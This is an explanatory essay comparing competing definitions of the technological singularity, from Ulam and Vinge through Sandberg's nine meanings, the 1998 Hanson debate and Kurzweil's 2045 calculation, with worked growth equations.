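# Defining the technological singularity: the competing criteria, and whether biological evolution counts

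## The word and what a definition of it must do

The technological singularity is a supposed turning point in history brought about by technology. Mathematicians, computer scientists, economists and novelists have discussed it since the 1950s, often with artificial intelligence in mind, but they disagree about what the term refers to. Some mean the arrival of minds that far surpass human ones, however those minds come about (the superintelligence criterion). Others mean the point beyond which people living earlier could not foresee events (the prediction criterion), a period of ever faster growth in technology, knowledge or output (the acceleration criterion), or the point at which technology designs its own successors (the successor criterion).

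Two people could agree on every fact about a case and still disagree about whether the singularity had occurred, because they define it differently. Suppose a laboratory runs a program that writes its own next version. The program proposes changes, tests them and keeps what works, and the new version then repeats the process. People choose what the software should get better at, pay for the computers and decide when to stop. By the successor criterion, the singularity may already have happened in that laboratory, although anyone who stresses the words "its own" will reply that software working towards other people's goals is still a tool. By the superintelligence criterion, it has not happened as long as the staff can still outthink the program at most things. By the acceleration criterion, it has not happened if each version takes as long to produce as the one before and brings the same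 small gain. By the prediction criterion, the answer depends on whether an outsider could have said, some years earlier, roughly what the laboratory would be doing now.

### The word in mathematics and physics

The term is borrowed from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving as it does everywhere else. *The Singularity Isn't Simple! (However We Look at It)* (Grout, 2018) uses the standard example, y = 1/x. The function equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and it grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. As x approaches zero from the negative side, the function falls without limit. It has no value at x = 0, and no continuous path along the curve connects the two sides.

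A mathematical singularity need not involve infinity. *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) includes a dictionary sense of the word as a value at which a function has no derivative, that is, no slope. The absolute value of x, for example, equals 0 at x = 0 but has no slope there, because its V-shaped graph turns a corner.

In physics, "singularity" refers to the centre of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity give matter an infinite density and the known laws no longer apply. It is distinct from the event horizon, which an essay in The Sun Magazine describes as the black hole's border, inside which gravity is too strong for light to escape. An outside observer therefore cannot see what happens within the horizon.

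### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" first entered discussions of technology through an obituary, Stanislaw Ulam's *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam did not mention intelligent machines in that sentence or make clear whether the phrase was his own or von Neumann's. A more explicit definition, about progress becoming "incomprehensibly rapid and complicated", is often quoted with the sentence but does not appear in it. Danaylov repeats that definition but calls it alleged.

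"Essential singularity" is a technical term too. Near x = 0 the function 1/x at least grows in an orderly way. Near an essential singularity, a function of complex numbers comes as close as one likes to every possible value, however small a neighbourhood one examines. Nothing in the obituary shows that either man meant the phrase so strictly. On the next page, though, Ulam likens von Neumann's habit of forecasting from his knowledge of ancient history to "analytic continuation", the method by which mathematicians extend a function beyond the region where they first defined it. A singularity is the kind of point that can block such an extension. If Ulam had that picture in mind in both places, the word concerned the limits of forecasting from the start. (By his account von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War were mostly right. His expectation of another calamity soon afterwards was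 wrong, so forecasts can break down without any singularity to blame.)

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the term "technological singularity" its present use. In a 2001 interview reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first using it on a panel in 1982. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a short opinion piece he wrote for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983 as his first venture into the subject in print. He argued in the piece that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He also complained, as a novelist, that anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead had to put a nuclear war in between to keep the story's world intelligible.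 He developed the argument in a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993.

In the same 2001 interview, Vinge distinguished his idea from von Neumann's. He said they both expected an unknowable future, but von Neumann attributed it to technological progress itself, while Vinge thought the fundamental cause was technology creating something smarter than a human. The two most cited origins of the term therefore differ over what happens and why.

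Vinge's image also refers to the centre of the black hole, although the barrier to sight he needed is the event horizon. Later writers have mixed the two. A summary of his 1993 paper on ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* page refers to "the singularity at the edge of a black hole", where physicists would put the horizon. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who sorted the definitions into three schools in 2007, called Vinge's school the Event Horizon, as Danaylov reports. The distinction matters because what a horizon hides depends on where the observer stands, and people who live on the far side of it may find nothing hidden. By contrast, a breakdown of the laws themselves would affect everybody.

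Vinge's claims for the singularity metaphor grew more modest over time. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted in Elon University's record of predictions, he justified the name by saying that things are "completely unknowable" past that point. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) took from mathematics only the loss of some regularity, and added that nothing need become infinite. He took from physics the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable" than what came before.

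Grout doubts that the word "singularity" fits. The curve of 1/x has no path through x = 0, and a black hole has no known other side. But if the technological singularity happened one night while everyone slept, he points out, people would most likely wake up the next morning. The world might be very different, and it would probably carry on, at least for a while. He suspects that people sometimes confuse uncertainty with discontinuity, speaking as though the timeline had a break in it when they simply do not know what would follow.

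Grout's objection surely holds against anyone who takes 1/x as the model. It is weaker against Vinge's 2005 version, which requires only a corner in the curve, as in the V. But corners are fairly common in history. Vinge lists fire, agriculture and the printing press as changes to compare, and suggests that the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom is perhaps the closest analogy. Neither the mathematics nor the physics determines how large a change must be to count as a singularity, so a definition has to specify it.

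### Nine meanings

In his 2010 survey, *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg found nine meanings of the term in the literature. The table gives them in his order, each with one of the proponents he names.

| Meaning | In plain words | A proponent |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Ray Kurzweil, inventor and author |
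| Self-improving technology | Better technology makes it quicker to develop still better technology | Gary Flake, computer scientist |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves and so become smarter still, in a strong feedback loop | I. J. Good, mathematician |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates an intelligence greater than the human kind | Singularity Institute, a research organisation |
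| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict from present knowledge | Vernor Vinge |
| Phase transition | The world shifts to a new form of organisation, for example from humans to their successors | Valentin Turchin, cybernetician |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection pays more and more but becomes unstable, and a crisis ends the old pattern | Didier Sornette, physicist |
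| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is where it stops speeding up and starts to slow | Theodore Modis, forecaster |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field reaches infinity at a finite date | Few, if any; perhaps the physicist Frank Tipler |

Several of these overlap, and many writers hold more than one. Sandberg, who notes that even Vinge's 1993 paper uses several, sees three major groupings: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. The acceleration and prediction criteria correspond to the first two. The third combines a process with its result, and either can occur without the other. Biologists might raise human intelligence far above its present level without any machine designing anything, and the laboratory described earlier might run through a hundred generations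 of software without producing a mind that surpasses its staff. The third grouping therefore needs two criteria, a superintelligence criterion for the result and a successor criterion for the process. The successor criterion covers both Flake's self-improving technology and Good's explosion.

John Smart, a futurist whose definition Danaylov quotes, makes much the same division. He expects technology to become fully autonomous in its self-development, to surpass humans in mental complexity, or to improve itself at effectively instantaneous speed. If only one of these happens at first, he thinks the others will soon follow. He separately mentions, and rejects, the view that later events must be incomprehensible to existing humanity. Smart's account covers the successor, superintelligence, acceleration and prediction ideas, and one could accept or deny each without the others. The claim that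 they would arrive together is a forecast, so a definition that combines them assumes the forecast is true.

The other four rows of the table matter less as separate definitions. Complexity disasters, inflexion points and infinite progress are all claims about the shape of a growth curve, so they belong with acceleration. Phase transitions are a wider class. Sandberg's biological examples include the evolution of self-replication, multicellular organisms and societies, so this meaning fits best with the idea that nature has had singularities.

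### By steps, by results or by rule of thumb

Two definitions can describe the same event in quite different ways. Grout distinguishes process-based, results-based and heuristic definitions, and complains that most accounts of the singularity conflate them.

A process-based definition has the form "the singularity will occur when…" and lists the developments that would have to occur and combine. Grout's own example starts from factories that already automate production and engineers who already use software to automate parts of design. Combining automated design with automated production would give automated replication, and adding something that steers each generation towards improvement would turn replication into evolution. Such a definition lets an observer check progress one step at a time. In 2018 Grout judged that every step still had gaps, from the human mediation between pieces of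 design software to the supply of raw materials. He found it hardest to explain what would do the steering, which people do in the imagined laboratory.

A results-based definition sets a test of the form "the singularity will have occurred when…", regardless of how that result is reached. Grout proposes the moment when a 3D printer, without help, makes an identical copy of itself. With some extra lines of code, it then makes a slightly better copy, which makes a better one still. The test does not use the word "intelligence", which he considers an advantage. He concedes that people could still argue over whether the exact moment was the first copy, the extra code or the first improved copy.

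Grout considers definitions that refer to AI, or to artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely AI with abilities like a human's), heuristic at best. Under these definitions, the singularity will come as machines become more intelligent. But there is no agreed measure of machine intelligence, and even if there were, nobody would know what score to wait for. Grout does not call such definitions wrong, only unhelpful in practice. That seems fair for 2018 but a little harsh as a general rule, since people can use a rule of thumb to decide what to monitor, even if they can't use it to determine when the singularity has arrived.

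### Four tests

People use the word "singularity" to make forecasts and to argue about whether those forecasts have come true, so a definition of it must pass four tests.

A definition should pick out one event or one period. In Sandberg's account, the economist Robin Hanson describes economic history as a series of growth modes (hunting, farming, industry), each far faster than the one before. If any shift between modes counts as a singularity, there have been several, and "the singularity" does not refer to a single event. Vinge's 2005 talk allows for a hard takeoff, a transition that might take less than 100 hours, and a soft one that lasts years and whose beginning and end people might dispute. Such disputes are a lesser problem, since the Industrial Revolution has no exact beginning or end either. But a definition fails if it fits every part of a long trend equally well, because it gives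 no reason to choose one decade over another.

A definition should also let an observer tell that the event has happened. Results-based definitions do this best. In the printer test, for example, someone can stand in the room and watch. The observer need not be able to tell at the time, since historians date many events well after they happen. A definition that only historians could apply would still be valid, but it would be a poor guide for anyone who hoped to act on it.

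The third requirement is that no past event should satisfy the definition. Sandberg cites David LePoire, who fitted S-shaped curves to the history of physics and found their centre at 1925. If the singularity is the inflexion point, it has already happened, at least in physics. That conclusion is coherent, but most people who use the word mean something that had not happened by 1925, or by the invention of farming, so a definition that such old events satisfy does not capture what they mean. The successor criterion is most at risk of failing this test, because living things were producing modified successors for billions of years before there were engineers.

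Finally, the definition should not require something impossible. Infinite progress at a finite date is impossible on any ordinary view of physics, which explains why Sandberg could find hardly anyone to defend it. He also warns against dismissing the singularity as unphysical too quickly, as some critics do because they assume it requires a real infinity. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain mathematical singularities, which physicists treat as marks of where a theory stops applying. A growth equation that runs to infinity in a certain year may fit the decades before it quite well, and the infinity then indicates that some other factor must take over before that year. Such an equation can be evidence of a coming change, but a definition that required the infinity itself would never be met.

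## Greater-than-human intelligence and the limit of prediction

In his symposium paper *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) combines the superintelligence and prediction criteria. He treats an unforeseeable future as a consequence of superhuman minds, and many readers have taken the two criteria as a single definition. Yet either could be met without the other. Superhuman minds might do roughly what people had expected, and the future might become impossible to foresee without them, as it would on the eve of a large nuclear war.

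### Four routes to a superhuman mind

Vinge lists four ways in which the new minds might come about:

- Computers may "wake up" and turn out to be superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks may wake up together with their users, as one entity.
- The interface between people and computers may become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists may find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

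The first three depend on better computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Vinge based his forecast on that trend, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Only the first route is artificial intelligence in the ordinary sense, so a mind can meet the superintelligence criterion whether it runs on silicon, living cells or both. Vinge thought that the routes through people, which he called intelligence amplification, were probably easier than building a mind from nothing, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. He said that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test available at the time.

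He justified his emphasis on intelligence by comparing it with evolution. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try everything out in the real world. People can run through possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than selection does. He argued that minds running such simulations at much higher speeds would differ from us as radically as we differ from other animals.

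Technical progress without such minds would not be a singularity in his sense. It would bring "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". In his scenario where the singularity fails to happen, engineers have very powerful hardware but cannot automate the design work that further improvement requires, so performance levels off. People might remember the period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. The biologist Gunther Stent had predicted an end of this kind in 1969, and he acknowledged that the development of transhuman intelligence would upset his forecast.

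Vinge applied the same reasoning to nanotechnology in 1998. He agreed that machines able to build things molecule by molecule would not bring about a singularity on their own, because the tools and design problems would become too complex for human designers. He also proposed a half-serious law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", to describe a world in which software never catches up. Under this law, the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so each tenfold gain in hardware yields the same fixed improvement. He would take it as a sign that the Counterpoint held if programmers went on writing deterministic software, and as a sign that the singularity was coming if the most powerful systems came to rely on non-deterministic, biological methods. Today's neural networks, which engineers train on data rather than write line by line, look much more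 like the second case.

This argument depends on human understanding being a bottleneck that only a greater mind can remove. The economist Robin Hanson disputed that. He argued that an individual can handle only so much complexity, but groups already manage systems that no single member understands, and he saw no reason why progress should halt without superintelligence. If he is right, the technical riches could keep accumulating without any superhuman mind, and Vinge's refusal to call the result a singularity is a choice about words. That choice is reasonable because it reserves the term for one kind of cause, but it doesn't settle whether a future without superhuman minds would be less dramatic.

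### Why it seems impossible to predict a smarter mind

Vinge reports that science fiction writers, who had once set their wildest stories millions of years ahead, began to feel "an opaque wall across the future". He does not give the argument for this limit on prediction step by step, but readers can reconstruct it.

Suppose Ann can predict what Ben will choose in every situation. She can then do as well as Ben at anything by making the choices she predicts he would make. So if Ben is more capable than Ann, she cannot predict all his choices. By the same reasoning, people cannot predict all the choices of superhuman minds, and therefore cannot predict the events those choices will shape. *Re: The Singularity*, a July 1998 post on the Extropians mailing list (a forum for enthusiasts of future technology), replies to a correspondent who had put the argument more briefly. He wrote that if he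 could predict a superintelligence's choices, it would not be a superintelligence, "or I would be its peer".

The argument holds up reasonably well until its last step, and chess shows what goes wrong there. A club player facing the world champion cannot say what the champion's next move will be. If she could do so reliably, she would be playing at the champion's strength. But she can say with great confidence that she will lose. The Elo system for rating chess players expresses this as a formula. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of

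1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The formula contains nothing about moves. As the gap in strength widens, the weaker player finds the moves harder to guess and the result easier.

The forecast also requires knowing the rules of the game and that the champion wants to win. Someone who suspected the champion of letting a child win could not use the formula. For superhuman minds, the laws of nature take the place of the rules, and people know a good deal about those laws. It is much harder to know what such minds would want, and most of the disagreement over the prediction criterion is ultimately about that.

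### The objections of 1998

For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and a two-week open discussion followed on the Extropians list. Vinge noted that in earlier conversations people had mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one. This group mostly attacked the claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

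The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three claims in Vinge: that progress will become extremely fast (Verticality), that minds greater than human will exist (Superintelligence), and that nobody can know what comes afterwards (Unpredictability). He asked what we should say if the first two turned out to be true and the third false. We could say that there was no singularity, or that there was one and Vinge had misdescribed it. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people would not talk past one another.

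He thought it unfortunate that anyone had made Unpredictability part of the definition. The claim is very strong because it means that knowledge of the world after the singularity is impossible to obtain, not just scarce. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they could not foresee how anything they did now would affect the world afterward.

Bostrom also predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent superintelligences competed, he expected that forecasters could use economic reasoning to predict parts of their behaviour. His most ambitious suggestion, the "track hypothesis", assumes that people will create the first superintelligence, or become it, and so can influence its values. The superintelligence will then have the power to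 rearrange the world to suit those values. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time and work out which state of the world would best satisfy each one. The world would probably end up in one of those states.

This is the chess forecast on a very large scale, and it depends just as much on knowing what the player wants. Bostrom allowed that a superintelligence might acquire unintended values, but only if its makers committed a serious mistake, whereas unintended values may in fact be the more common outcome. He also conceded that a forecaster who knew the superintelligence's ruling value might be unable to compute which arrangement of matter would maximise it, or to imagine what living there would be like. His argument still refutes the claim that *nothing* can be foreseen, because a few successful predictions are enough to do so.

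The physicist Michael Nielsen took an unpredictable future to be one in which we had to give all outcomes equal probability, and he thought it ridiculous to claim that of the world after superintelligence. Forecasts are rarely certain, but they can still identify likely outcomes. Nobody could be sure who would win the American presidential election of 1996, for example, but the evidence beforehand made a Clinton victory very likely. At the least, physics and mathematics rule some things out. Apparently no mind can send a signal faster than light. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only principles known since the 1920s. People can therefore learn what future technology cannot do without knowing what it will be. Nielsen was less confident about forecasting politics or social institutions, which are already hard to forecast.

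In his own comment, Hanson criticized Vinge's comparison of humans with goldfish. He argued that a goldfish does not understand us because it seems incapable of abstract understanding, a limitation people do not have. Theories of language and computation, he pointed out, draw a sharp divide between restricted systems and general ones that can express almost anything. He placed humans on the general side, so they could understand a greater mind at least in outline, given enough time and a patient explanation. *Re: The Singularity* took a similar view but added that the understanding might come too late. An old processor might work out codes that a much newer one changes every day, but the answer would be out of date by the time it was found.

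The goldfish comparison may underestimate how much a goldfish knows. Hal Finney, a software developer who joined the open discussion, observed that butterflies avoid large animals, including people. A butterfly has no idea what a person is thinking, but it can often predict the one thing about people that matters to it. Finney concluded that we might predict some aspects of superhuman behaviour, at our own level of detail, while most of it remained beyond us.

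In his replies, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim that superhumans would be unknowable, but he now defended a milder one, that their existence would lead to progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He also described a superhuman that people could imagine fairly well. Its conscious part would be no deeper than a human mind, but it would draw on an enormously richer unconscious and so appear to have extraordinarily good intuition. He added that if the transition were slow, thinking about what such minds might be like would be a matter of life and death. Hanson wrote to the list that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, and that the refined description was hard to object to.

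The milder claim, that progress will become less understandable, is much more plausible, but it makes a poor criterion because it does not specify how much less. A critic could argue that quantum mechanics already meets it.

### Whose horizon?

*Re: The Singularity* points out that people in 1798 could not have predicted 1898, and people in 1898 could not have predicted 1998. By the prediction criterion, everyone has always had a singularity ahead of them. The technologist Alexander Chislenko, another of Hanson's commentators, preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because a horizon recedes as the observer advances. He thought most people had already reached that point, since they no longer understood how the technology around them was developing.

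The prediction criterion therefore needs a specified observer, date and question to identify a particular time. For example, "beyond what a well-informed person in 1993 could foresee about household technology" might refer to a definite year. If none of these is specified, past events satisfy the criterion repeatedly, and the singularity itself never arrives.

Vinge accepted part of this. In the open discussion he agreed that "horizon" would be the more accurate word for what a person who became greater than human would see. But he kept the word "singularity" because he thought the change would be too large for anyone to pass through as the same person. He compared it to an early embryo growing into a child. The child includes everything the embryo was, yet "the embryo's horizon moved" is an odd description of that growth. His defence shows that there may be nobody who can compare the views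 from both sides. It does not remove the observer, since the embryo and the child are still two points of view.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) imagines a society of software minds that keep acquiring more computing power, and considers how differently it might appear to insiders, the minds themselves, and to outsiders, ordinary humans who do not take part. If the society turns a fixed amount of matter into ever better computers, the outsiders at first see it speed up. They can record it and study it in slow motion, though they fall further and further behind. Later their recorders cannot keep up. They can still measure coarse quantities like those used in thermodynamics, but Hutter doubts that they would connect what they see with intelligence at all. To them, the process might look like a black hole watched from a safe distance.

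Hutter supports this with information theory. A computing society has good reasons to compress its data, and perfectly compressed data look like random noise. The more efficiently the insiders stored and exchanged information, the more their world would look like noise. That seems right for an eavesdropper who doesn't know how the data were compressed, but the argument applies less well to the insiders' effects on the outside world. If the society expanded by turning more and more matter into computers, Hutter expects outsiders to compete with it for resources and lose, which they would easily notice.

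The insiders may notice nothing unusual. If a mind and its simulated surroundings both run a thousand times faster, the simulated clock on the wall advances by the same amount between thoughts as before. If computing resources are fixed, Hutter expects the insiders to have new inventions, fashions and art, but he classes most of this as ordinary change. He asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened at all if neither group experiences one. It is hard to say that it has under the prediction criterion. The answer is clearer under the superintelligence criterion, because that criterion concerns what the minds can do, regardless of who observes them.

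### No single date for superintelligence

The superintelligence criterion is also difficult to apply because "greater than human" assumes a single scale. Vinge distinguishes two ways of being greater. A "weakly superhuman" mind is a human-equivalent mind that runs faster. "Strong superhumanity" would be something more. To explain the difference, he imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed, which might never reach one human insight even after a thousand years of thinking. A weakly superhuman mind could outdo people wherever thinking time is the obstacle, yet be no better at problems that require an idea no human would have.

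Artificial systems also surpass the best humans at different intellectual tasks at different times, if they do so at all. They passed that point in arithmetic long ago and in chess in the 1990s. If superintelligence means surpassing people at something, pocket calculators were superintelligent. If it means surpassing them at everything, as in the definition of an ultraintelligent machine that Vinge quotes from I. J. Good, a single task at which machines had not done so could delay the singularity indefinitely, even if they were far better than people at all the others. A definition that requires surpassing people at "most tasks" lies between the two, but it needs a list of tasks and a decision about how much each one counts.

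The same difficulty arises at a lower threshold. In September 2026, people disagreed about whether OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra was AGI, which requires only roughly human abilities. Some of the evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of environments that are all solvable by humans. The best frontier model scored 0.50 per cent when the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported two scores for Astra from the same day. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working information. OpenAI said that Astra had saturated the benchmark. ARC Prize said that it was not claiming Astra was AGI, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of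 such claims, disputed the label.

The dispute mixed two questions. The first was whether the surrounding software is part of the mind under test or outside help, which Vinge's example of a doctor with a workstation also raises. The second was how much a near-perfect score on one kind of task proves about other kinds, which no score on that benchmark could settle. A mind that *far* surpassed people would cause fewer such arguments, because small differences in the test would no longer change the verdict. The criterion may therefore be hard to apply in the years around the event, though easy long afterward.

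Vinge's second route causes a more serious problem. If a network and its users can together count as one mind, it is not obvious why a company should not. Damien Sullivan, another of the commentators, noted that supposedly no one person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet a company builds them. He concluded that, as far as superhuman beings and their achievements went, the singularity had already happened. Vinge recalled that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference had made much the same point and dated the singularity to centuries earlier. To exclude old institutions, the criterion has to compare the new mind with human organisations as well as with individuals. That is a much stricter test, since a machine could outthink every living person one at a time and still be less capable than a large research institute.

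Even a mind that met that standard might not transform the world quickly. The philosopher Max More argued in Hanson's collection that a superintelligence would need money, experiments and other people's cooperation, and would have to work largely at the pace of slower organisations. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Vinge, answering a similar point from the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, thought that superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure and depend little on the people left behind. If More is right, the superintelligence criterion could be met before the turning point, which would come only when the pace of change rose, if it ever did.

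## Accelerating growth

The acceleration criterion defines the singularity by the pace of change, whatever minds or machines cause it. Ray Kurzweil makes the best-known case for it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he describes the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expects it in 2045, a date he derives from what he calls the law of accelerating returns.

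### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns describes a feedback loop in which each stage of a technology gives engineers better tools for building the next, so the next stage comes sooner. He finds that the rate at which new technical approaches replace old ones doubles every ten years. He also finds that the power of information technologies, which he measures by price, speed, capacity and bandwidth, was doubling about every year when he wrote.

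Kurzweil adds a second feedback loop, in which people invest more in improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. Computing grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to an industry with revenues above a trillion dollars by 2005. He concludes that the rate of exponential growth is itself growing exponentially.

Critics often reply that every technology runs into limits. Kurzweil agrees, but he expects each method to grow until it exhausts its potential and then be replaced by another. His law concerns the whole succession of methods, so the end of progress in silicon transistors would not refute it.

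If the pace of change doubles every decade, the twenty-first century will bring about a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth, because ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. Kurzweil puts the two centuries at roughly 20 and 20,000 years of progress, measured at the pace of the year 2000. (Adding up a pace that doubles every ten years gives nearer 14 and 15,000, but the ratio is the same.)

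His most famous evidence is a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. It spans both biology and technology because he treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. The chart plots the time from each milestone to the next against how long ago the milestone happened, with logarithmic scales on both axes, and the points fall close to a straight line. He gets much the same line from fifteen different lists of events.

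The line on Kurzweil's chart is weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems. At both ends, the wait between one milestone and the next is about half the time from the first of them to the present. Life began a little under four billion years ago, and complex cells appeared two billion years later. The personal computer was about 30 years old when Kurzweil wrote, and the Web had followed it by fourteen years. If every wait fit this pattern, infinitely many milestones would fall before the present, and the singularity would have occurred on the day he drew the chart. The pattern more likely comes from how people choose milestones. Sandberg warns that we have more data about recent times, that recent events may look more dramatic, and that it is easy to pick points that fit one's expectations. He cites a formula by Gerald Hawkins, based on five data points, in which fundamental shifts in human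 thought converge on the year 2053. The falling price of computation is much better evidence because anyone can measure it.

### How Kurzweil arrives at 2045

Kurzweil derives the date from the price of computation. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), by the AI forecasting project AI Impacts, reconstructs the calculation from his book. He estimates that all living human brains perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second. In the early 2030s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world to spend about $10¹² a year on computing. That spending is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new computers would add 10²⁶ calculations per second, equal to his estimate for all living human brains.

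Kurzweil does not count this as the singularity, because he thinks it would not yet expand our intelligence profoundly enough. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. The computing capacity produced in a year would then be 10³⁵ calculations per second, a billion times the total for all human brains. On the book's website, he gives 2045 as the year for that factor of a billion.

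AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil does not explain why he chose a billion. The figure might serve as an upper bound, since something disruptive should surely have happened by then. But it is unclear why adding computing power equal to all of humanity's each year would leave the world largely unchanged, while adding a billion times as much would transform it. The calculation also covers only hardware. Kurzweil accepts that machines need the right software too, and he expects it to come from brain research, which he believes is also advancing exponentially. He does not compare the pace of that research with that of hardware, so the software could arrive later than the hardware.

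Another problem is that the 2045 date depends on growth speeding up considerably. The computing power that $1,000 buys would have to rise from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ calculations per second, a billionfold increase that takes 30 doublings. Fitting them between the early 2030s and 2045 requires a doubling about every six months, but the 2005 book reported a doubling about every year.

By Kurzweil's own figures, the computing power a dollar buys has not yet begun to double every year. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as when *The Singularity Is Near* appeared, with a doubling time of about sixteen months. Yearly doubling over the same 18 years or so would have given a factor of about 260,000. Even if $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second on schedule, the 30 further doublings needed to reach the threshold would take 40 years at a steady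 sixteen months each, moving the date to about 2070.

The sequel still dates the singularity to 2045 and still predicts that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test by conversing in text indistinguishably from a person. But its opening pages define the singularity as the point at which people merge with AI and extend their minds "many millions-fold" by connecting their brains to computers in the cloud. That is a different threshold from a year's output of computers with a billion times humanity's intelligence, and there is no obvious reason why both should be reached in the same year.

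Kurzweil insists in both books that growth rates will stay finite. In the sequel, he calls "singularity" a metaphor for our inability to comprehend such a radical shift with our present intelligence, so he also draws on the prediction criterion.

### Why exponential growth gives no date

Exponential growth follows the equation

x′ = kx,

where x is the quantity that grows, x′ is its increase per year and k is the growth rate. In any period of s years, x multiplies by e^(ks), whenever the period begins. At 3 per cent a year a quantity doubles about every 23 years, and it does so however large it already is. Every stretch of the curve is therefore a scaled copy of every other stretch.

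Kurzweil often refers to the "knee of the curve", where exponential growth becomes noticeable. In 2005 he thought technology was beginning to reach it, and in the sequel he dates the sharply steepening part to the early 2020s. But the position of the knee depends on how much of the curve one draws. On a graph of 2^t from t = 0 to t = 10, the curve seems to steepen sharply at around t = 7. If the graph extends to t = 20, the curve looks flat at 7 and seems to steepen at around 17.

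Exponential growth alone fits every decade equally well, so it fails the test that a definition should pick out one event. Kurzweil's parable of the lily pads contains such an event only because the lake has a definite size. The pads double every few days, but for months the owner of the lake sees only small patches. He goes on holiday when they cover less than 1 per cent of the water. Seven doublings multiply the area by 128, so he returns to find the lake covered and his fish dead. Nobody knows whether technology as a whole has a comparable limit, or where it would be. Kurzweil's date passes the test only because of the added factor of a billion.

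### Growth that becomes infinite

A slightly stronger feedback changes the mathematics completely. Suppose that

x′ = kx^(1+e),

where e is now a number that measures the extra feedback. The growth rate is kxᵉ, so if e is above zero, the rate rises as x rises. If x starts at 1, the solution is

x = (1 − ekt)^(−1/e),

which becomes infinite at t = 1/(ek). The table shows x for k = 0.03, which means growth of 3 per cent a year at the start.

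| Years | e = 0 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.35 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| 20 | 1.82 | 2.04 | 2.50 |
| 30 | 2.46 | 3.31 | 10 |
| 33 | 2.69 | 3.92 | 100 |
| 60 | 6.05 | 100 | past the infinity |
| 66 | 7.24 | 10,000 | past the infinity |
| Infinite at | never | 67 years | 33 years |

With e = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes 16.7 years, the second 8.3 and the third 4.2, and infinitely many of them fit into 33.3 years.

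The infinity means only that the growth regime must change before that date. If growth stops at a high enough value of x, the exact value barely affects the date. With e = 1, x reaches 100 four months before the infinity and a million about 18 minutes before it. An exponential at 3 per cent a year takes 307 years to get from 100 to a million. Finite-time growth can therefore indicate a date without anyone choosing a threshold.

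But the forecaster needs to know e. Reducing it from 0.5 to 0.1 moves the infinity from 67 years away to 333, yet the table's first row shows that the curves differ little after ten years. Kurzweil doubted that anyone could justify an exponent above 1, that is, an e above zero. He preferred a milder feedback, arguing that a network's value to each user grows only with the logarithm of its size. Such growth is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, though squaring the logarithm is enough to produce an infinity.

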